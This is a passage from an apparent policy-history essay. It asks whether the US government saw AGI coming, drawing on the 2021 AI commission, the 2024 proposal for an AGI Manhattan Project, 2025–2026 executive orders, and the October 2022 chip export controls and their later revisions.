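The two readings are compatible if different parts of the government viewed AI differently. Parts of the Pentagon and a few congressional committees took AI seriously from about 2014 onward. The people who set budgets mostly did not, and a race between states requires the funding they control. The commission is therefore strong evidence that some American officials saw AI as a strategic technology, and moderate evidence that the state as a whole had not acted on that view.

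### One paragraph on AGI

In the draft, the commissioners discussed a broad range of AI uses, including drone swarms, disinformation, cyberattacks, the sorting of intelligence, and software that watches livestock for signs of illness. They were quite sober about the technology, warning that "trying to employ AI is a slog even after the science is settled".

The commission gave AGI one paragraph. It described AGI as a phrase "some researchers" used for extending AI beyond narrow expertise, and accepted that more general AI would have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security. It called breakthroughs "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but still thought the United States should work toward systems with more human-like capabilities. Its evidence that anyone was trying to build AGI was two online lists of companies, including one called "9 Companies Doing Exceptional Work In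 AGI, Just Like OpenAI". If the government had considered AGI decisive, it would presumably have asked its intelligence agencies who was trying to build it.

The phrase "decades away" comes from the draft. The published chapter, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, keeps the passage's heading and its opening sentence, which contrasts the "narrow and deep competencies" of existing AI with human abilities. It also keeps a warning that AI is hard to forecast, since few people five years earlier would have predicted systems that write almost like humans. The commissioners had noticed the technology that would soon make many people take AGI seriously, but they still wrote "decades away" in their draft.

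The commission wrote in its executive summary that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". In its view, a country gains an advantage by leading in thousands of useful applications, but there is no finish line. People who expect superintelligence tend to think there is a finish line, and that whoever crosses it first may not have to share power afterwards. The passage is therefore close to being evidence against the commission's awareness of AGI.

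The commissioners also showed little awareness that AI could escape human control by outwitting the people in charge. They worried that AI-enabled weapons could escalate a conflict, and they wanted people to keep control of nuclear launches, but both concerns were about handing decisions to unreliable machines.

### The 2024 proposal for an AGI programme

Less than four years later, another body that advises Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, made 32 recommendations. The first, in November 2024, was the Manhattan Project-style AGI programme that dismayed some safety advocates. According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It wanted Congress to allow broad, multiyear contracts with AI companies, and the Pentagon to give the project a "DX"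 rating, which gives a programme priority for materials and suppliers.

This clearly shows awareness of AGI. The evidence about China was less clear. eWeek's *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* quotes the commission as saying that China was pursuing "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts to develop advanced AI models". That was true, but a country can want excellent models without trying to reach AGI first. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and adviser to the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, went further and told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI.

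Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" may have prompted the recommendation, but the similarity between them is not enough to show that it did. The essay had come out five months earlier, had readers in Washington, and predicted that the US government would end up running an AGI project much like the Manhattan Project. However, Sam Altman had reportedly used the same comparison with intelligence officials in 2017, and a commission on competition with China would hardly have needed the essay to think of a national crash programme. The essay may well have made AGI sound more urgent to the commissioners or their staff.

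If Aschenbrenner did persuade the commission, the case would fit Karnofsky's worry well. Aschenbrenner wrote about the danger of failing to control superintelligence, but the commission's recommendation covered money, contracts and priority, and omitted that danger.

The proposal had little support at first. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, did not mention AGI. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that works on defence, welcomed the omission because the term was poorly defined and of little use in making policy. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the 2021 commission, had come to take superintelligence very seriously by March 2025, but he opposed an AGI Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote that month with Dan Hendrycks, a prominent safety advocate at the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang of Scale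 AI, warned that China would see an American bid for superintelligence as a threat and might sabotage it.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission in an order that compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, opens by describing America as in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI. It directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research, for example on energy and new materials. The order repeats the 2024 commission's comparison but does not adopt AGI as the goal.

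Safety advocates were meanwhile raising AGI with Congress themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a forum that the federation held in the Capitol in September 2025 with the Future of Life Institute. Participants discussed what AGI could mean for national security and which warning signs would show that AI was becoming more general and autonomous. Members of Congress have therefore had advocates' help in understanding AGI since then.

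### Did the government know that AGI was coming?

In March 2025 Ben Buchanan told Ezra Klein that he did not love the term AGI, but that systems fitting it would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency. Klein had heard similar timescales from people in the AI companies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's forecasts, replied that Klein was probably wrong about the timing. The sceptics on LessWrong objected instead that a government that really knew AGI was coming would have behaved differently.

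The Biden administration did somewhat more than they acknowledged. In October 2023 Biden issued a binding order that required companies to report on the training of very large AI models and named the "evasion of human control or oversight" as one of the dangers such models might pose. However, the order did not require companies to slow down, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

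The interview's title, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", is therefore an overstatement. Buchanan reliably described what he and some colleagues believed, but they had not turned that belief into a policy that outlasted them. His career also complicates any claim that the government worked this out alone, since before he joined the White House he had led the programme on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, an institution built with money from AI safety funders.

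### The "super intelligence" order of 2026

American officials now have to use the word superintelligence whether or not they believe in it. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order called *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order was meant to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026) noted that Trump had discussed AI risks with nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders at lunchtime. But Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

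Trump's order renamed AI before the new term had a settled meaning, and he gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than 60 days later, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI". Trump, who had previously dismissed the danger, said on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

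The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order from that June, is a better guide to official thinking. In it, Trump declared that advanced AI made the nation stronger but also brought "new national security considerations that require coordinated action". He was acknowledging that the most capable systems pose a problem of their own, which the 2021 commissioners had expected to be decades away. But Trump's phrase describes hackers using advanced AI at least as well as it describes AI that nobody can control.

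## The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls are the strongest evidence in the "already awake" argument that a government was acting on AI's importance as well as talking about it. The department imposed them even though American companies stood to lose sales, and did so almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

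### How the rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers American export controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send China any chip that was very fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips.

The bureau measured a chip's computing power by multiplying the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip could reach with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The threshold for exchanging data was 600 gigabytes per second. Chips that meet both thresholds suit data centres, where thousands of them work together to train one large model. Gregory Allen explained in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis published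 by the Washington think tank CSIS, that Chinese buyers could still get powerful chips for video game consoles.

The rule blocked chips including Nvidia's A100, according to Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023). The A100, then a standard chip for training AI, only just qualified. It exchanges 600 gigabytes per second and performs about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 16 × 312 = 4,992. Scientists usually simulate nuclear weapons with 64-bit numbers, on which the A100 performs at most 19.5 trillion operations per second, for a score of 64 × 19.5 = 1,248. It crossed the threshold only because it is so fast at the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use. The bureau addressed weapons simulation with a separate restriction on supplying Chinese supercomputers, which it defined partly by their speed with 64-bit numbers. Officials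 may have had other aims too, but they must have had AI in mind when they wrote the chip threshold.

A ban on Nvidia's chips alone might have backfired by handing its Chinese customers to Chinese competitors. Allen pointed out that the rest of the rule dealt with this problem by making it hard for China to produce such chips itself. American firms needed a licence to supply equipment to Chinese factories that made any of these:

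- logic chips, which do the calculating, at the 16-nanometre generation or a more advanced one
- short-term memory chips (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below
- long-term memory chips (NAND) with 128 or more layers.

The bureau also restricted the activities of "US persons", which include American citizens, permanent residents and companies. They now needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make such chips, for example by servicing its machines, even if every machine came from another country.

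The foreign direct product rule was the most far-reaching part of the controls. It applies American law to certain goods made abroad using American technology, software or equipment, which almost every advanced chip factory uses. A Taiwanese factory therefore could not make a restricted chip for a Chinese designer without American permission. The bureau applied a wider version of the rule to 28 Chinese organisations it had already blacklisted, including iFlytek, which China's science ministry had chosen in 2017 to lead on speech.

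Most licence applications faced a "presumption of denial", so the requirement was close to a ban. The bureau made some allowance for factories in China owned by companies from friendly countries. It considered the equipment controls too urgent to wait for public comments, and they took effect the same day.

### As large a lead as possible

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had explained the reasoning behind the rule three weeks earlier. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that America had used a "sliding scale" in its export controls and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

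Under a sliding scale, China gets better chips each time American chips improve. Allen expected the Biden administration to hold its thresholds constant, so that the gap would grow every year. He thought the equipment controls went further and would push some Chinese factories below the level they had already reached.

The controls threatened Nvidia's sales in China. CSIS cited an estimate that the company made 95% of the AI chips sold there, and Nvidia had warned investors in August 2022 that new licence requirements could cost it about $400 million in sales in a single quarter. In the longer term, Chinese firms might also build alternatives and compete with Nvidia elsewhere. Governments do not usually take such risks with one of their most successful companies over a technology they consider ordinary. The controls came closer than anything else before ChatGPT to the costly action that the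 sceptics on LessWrong wanted to see, although companies bore most of the cost rather than the government.

Yet Sullivan did not present the policy as a response to AGI. In his speech, he treated AI as one of several computing technologies, and computing as one of three priorities, alongside biotechnology and clean energy. He also drew a lesson from the war in Ukraine that did not depend on any view about AGI. Sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, he said, which showed that export controls could weaken an enemy's forces over time.

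### What came before CSET

American officials had been restricting chip exports to hinder Chinese military programmes since 2015. In February of that year, the Obama administration blacklisted China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centres because it believed their machines supported work on nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, the university kept getting the best Intel processors through shell companies. This failure is one reason officials later stopped trying to separate military buyers from civilian ones.

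The first Trump administration went much further. It pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In 2019 it blacklisted the telecommunications company Huawei, and then several Chinese AI firms that it accused of helping to repress Muslims in Xinjiang. In 2020 it used a foreign direct product rule to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei. That December it blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and restricted its access to equipment for making the most advanced chips.

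Chris McGuire, who worked on China and technology in Biden's White House, has described the 2022 rule as an extension of this work. In a 2026 interview with Sebastian Mallaby in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he said that the Trump administration had "discovered" the legal device while trying to contain Huawei. Biden's officials used the same logic to deny certain kinds of chip to a whole country, rather than all advanced chips to one company.

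CSET did not exist in 2015 and had barely opened when the government blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, so it cannot have given American officials the idea of using chip controls against China. It may still have persuaded them to aim those controls at Chinese AI.

### From CSET to the White House

Open Philanthropy made its grant to CSET under its programme on the potential risks of advanced AI. The grant's stated purpose was to give policymakers nonpartisan, technically informed analysis of security and new technologies, starting with AI. This purpose did not commit CSET to any position on China or chips. Karnofsky, who later warned against the "competition" frame, was running Open Philanthropy at the time.

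CSET's researchers soon turned to chips. In April 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn argued that China could not build advanced chip factories if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refused to sell it the equipment. China would then have to buy its advanced chips from democracies, which could turn away buyers who meant to misuse the chips. Flynn had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. In another CSET paper that month, Khan and Alexander Mann explained why specialised chips mattered so much for AI. In August Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad* encouraged policymakers to think of modern AI as the product of data, algorithms and computing power.

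Khan and Buchanan joined the Biden White House, as did Jason Matheny, CSET's director, and Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow there. *WIRED*'s August 2025 history of the controls describes this group as central to the policy. Matheny had left to run the RAND Corporation by the time the rule came out, but the others were still in government. A proposal in a think tank paper had become US law, in a tougher form, in about two and a half years. Khan and Flynn had mainly wanted to restrict equipment and keep China dependent on imported chips, whereas the administration also restricted the best chips.

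### What officials wanted from the controls

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* opens with the bureau's official reasons. It notes China's intention, set out in the 2017 plan, to lead the world in AI by 2030, and accuses China of using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, jam enemy signals, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and watch its own citizens. These are all strategic uses of computing, though some don't involve AI. The bureau did not give AGI as a reason.

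Officials' private reasons varied more. According to *WIRED*, some thought AGI might be close and did not want China to get there first. Others were concerned about specific capabilities that AI might soon have, and still others about hypersonic missiles. Alan Estevez, who headed the bureau after a long career at the Pentagon, gave a reason that did not depend on AGI. He said when announcing the rule that he wanted to keep technology with military applications away from China's armed forces, intelligence agencies and security services.

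McGuire explains how people with such different expectations could agree. Some officials were certain that the "scaling laws" would hold, so that AI would keep improving predictably as developers used more computing power. McGuire thought this a strong possibility but "not at all a guarantee". He and his colleagues thought the controls worthwhile either way. If the laws held, computing power would become enormously valuable and America could deny it to China. If they didn't, the controls would still hamper Chinese weapons programmes.

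He also told Mallaby how valuable they had thought it would be to have a model that could think as well as humans "even at niche tasks, let alone at every task". The last phrase describes AGI fairly well. But he was speaking in 2026, when everyone knew that scaling had worked, and people tend to remember their correct predictions as firmer than they were.

In 2022 Sullivan held an exercise in the White House Situation Room on how an AI arms race with China might go, according to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, a summary of an interview with him. The possible outcomes included trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI, which is another sign that AGI came up at a high level. The results are classified, so it is unclear how likely the participants thought AGI was or whether the exercise affected the rule. Governments also rehearse events they consider improbable.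 Even so, the exercise went well beyond the 2021 commission's one paragraph on AGI.

None of these officials gave loss of control as a motive for the rule, and nothing in it restrained an American laboratory.

### Had anyone alerted the government?

There is a good case that the American state did this on its own. Two earlier administrations had restricted chip exports to China, the legal device came from the Huawei case, and the 2021 commission had called for tighter controls on equipment. Many of the people involved were also national security officials first. McGuire, a civil servant who had negotiated nuclear arms control with Russia, says he moved to emerging technology because he thought it would be as strategic in this century as nuclear weapons were in the last. Chhabra had worked at the Pentagon and on Obama's National Security Council before he joined CSET. CSET may have employed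 four future White House officials largely because it hired the kind of people a Democratic president would appoint anyway.

The other case rests on what was new in 2022. The earlier measures punished particular organisations, mostly over telecommunications, surveillance or weapons. The 2022 rule limited the computing power available to an entire country, with a threshold that closely fits AI training. Such a rule makes most sense to someone who believes that computing power drives progress in AI. Mallaby recalled that people inside the leading AI companies believed this in 2022 but that many people outside did not. CSET had been explaining the importance of computing power to Washington since 2020, and by 2022 some of the people who had done so were writing policy. They very probably influenced the rule.

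AI safety advocates and government officials can be hard to separate. Matheny, for example, could fairly count as an AI safety advocate who entered government or as a government official who cared about AI safety. He had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction and worked at Bostrom's institute, but he had also run the US intelligence community's research agency.

The government would probably have tightened controls on Chinese chipmaking around this time even without CSET. Relations with China were poor, both parties supported such measures, and Estevez did not need to believe in AGI to sign the rule. But without CSET, a nationwide limit on AI chips would probably have come later, perhaps only after ChatGPT had made the case for it obvious. Money from a funder concerned about AI safety seems to have affected the aim and timing of the controls more than the government's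 willingness to impose them.

CSET's chip papers dealt with supply chains and national advantage, so officials who took them as advice on competing with China understood them correctly. Karnofsky's worry was somewhat different, that officials would misunderstand warnings about catastrophe. The episode is therefore little evidence about whether such warnings backfire. It is better evidence that AI safety money can strengthen a government's competitive policies without any misunderstanding.

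### The controls since 2022

The Biden administration spent the rest of its term closing gaps in the controls. Nvidia had responded to the rule with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the bureau adjusted the thresholds (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*), and slower links no longer exempted a powerful chip. It also began requiring licences for exports to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, which Allen had identified as a likely smuggling route. In December 2024 it extended the controls to more equipment and to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*).

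Days before Biden left office in January 2025, the bureau issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which set up worldwide licensing for chips and extended controls beyond hardware to the weights of some advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

Trump's second administration has otherwise gone back and forth. It blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. In August it let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) likened this to turning the controls into a bargaining chip. A former official said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that "export controls aren't in vogue." In December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, whose performance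 score is more than three times the 2022 threshold.

A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Sellers must show, for instance, that the computing power they export will not exceed half of what they ship to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Such a cap keeps America ahead, but it is much closer to the old sliding scale than to Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead.

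Sullivan called the H200 decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* replied that such criticism made sense only if superintelligence was near, and that progress in AI seemed to have plateaued. Progress since then has undermined the claim of a plateau. The claim that the criticism depends on superintelligence being near is also too strong, since Estevez and McGuire both defended the original controls on grounds that would hold without superintelligence. Chhabra's argument in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* does not depend on superintelligence either. He wanted America and its allies to protect their advantage in chipmaking for as long as China could not make the technology itself.

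In 2026 the administration also restricted access to an AI model directly. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a private letter limiting foreign access to one of its models, though some details are not public.

McGuire had told Mallaby that Chinese companies could legally train their models on rented American cloud computers, and the latest change addresses that gap. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million on the bureau's scale for scoring chips, or roughly 2,400 A100s. The bureau also added licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, through which it feared chips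 might reach China. It formally removed most of Biden's framework, including the control on model weights.

The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), used the term "super intelligence" because Trump's September order required it, not because the bureau had adopted superintelligence as its reason for the rule. Giella reported that Trump has even called people who do not use the term "the enemy". In the announcement, the term describes chips and servers that already exist. The bureau's stated reason, which did not mention AGI, was to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions and using sensitive technology in ways that threaten national security.
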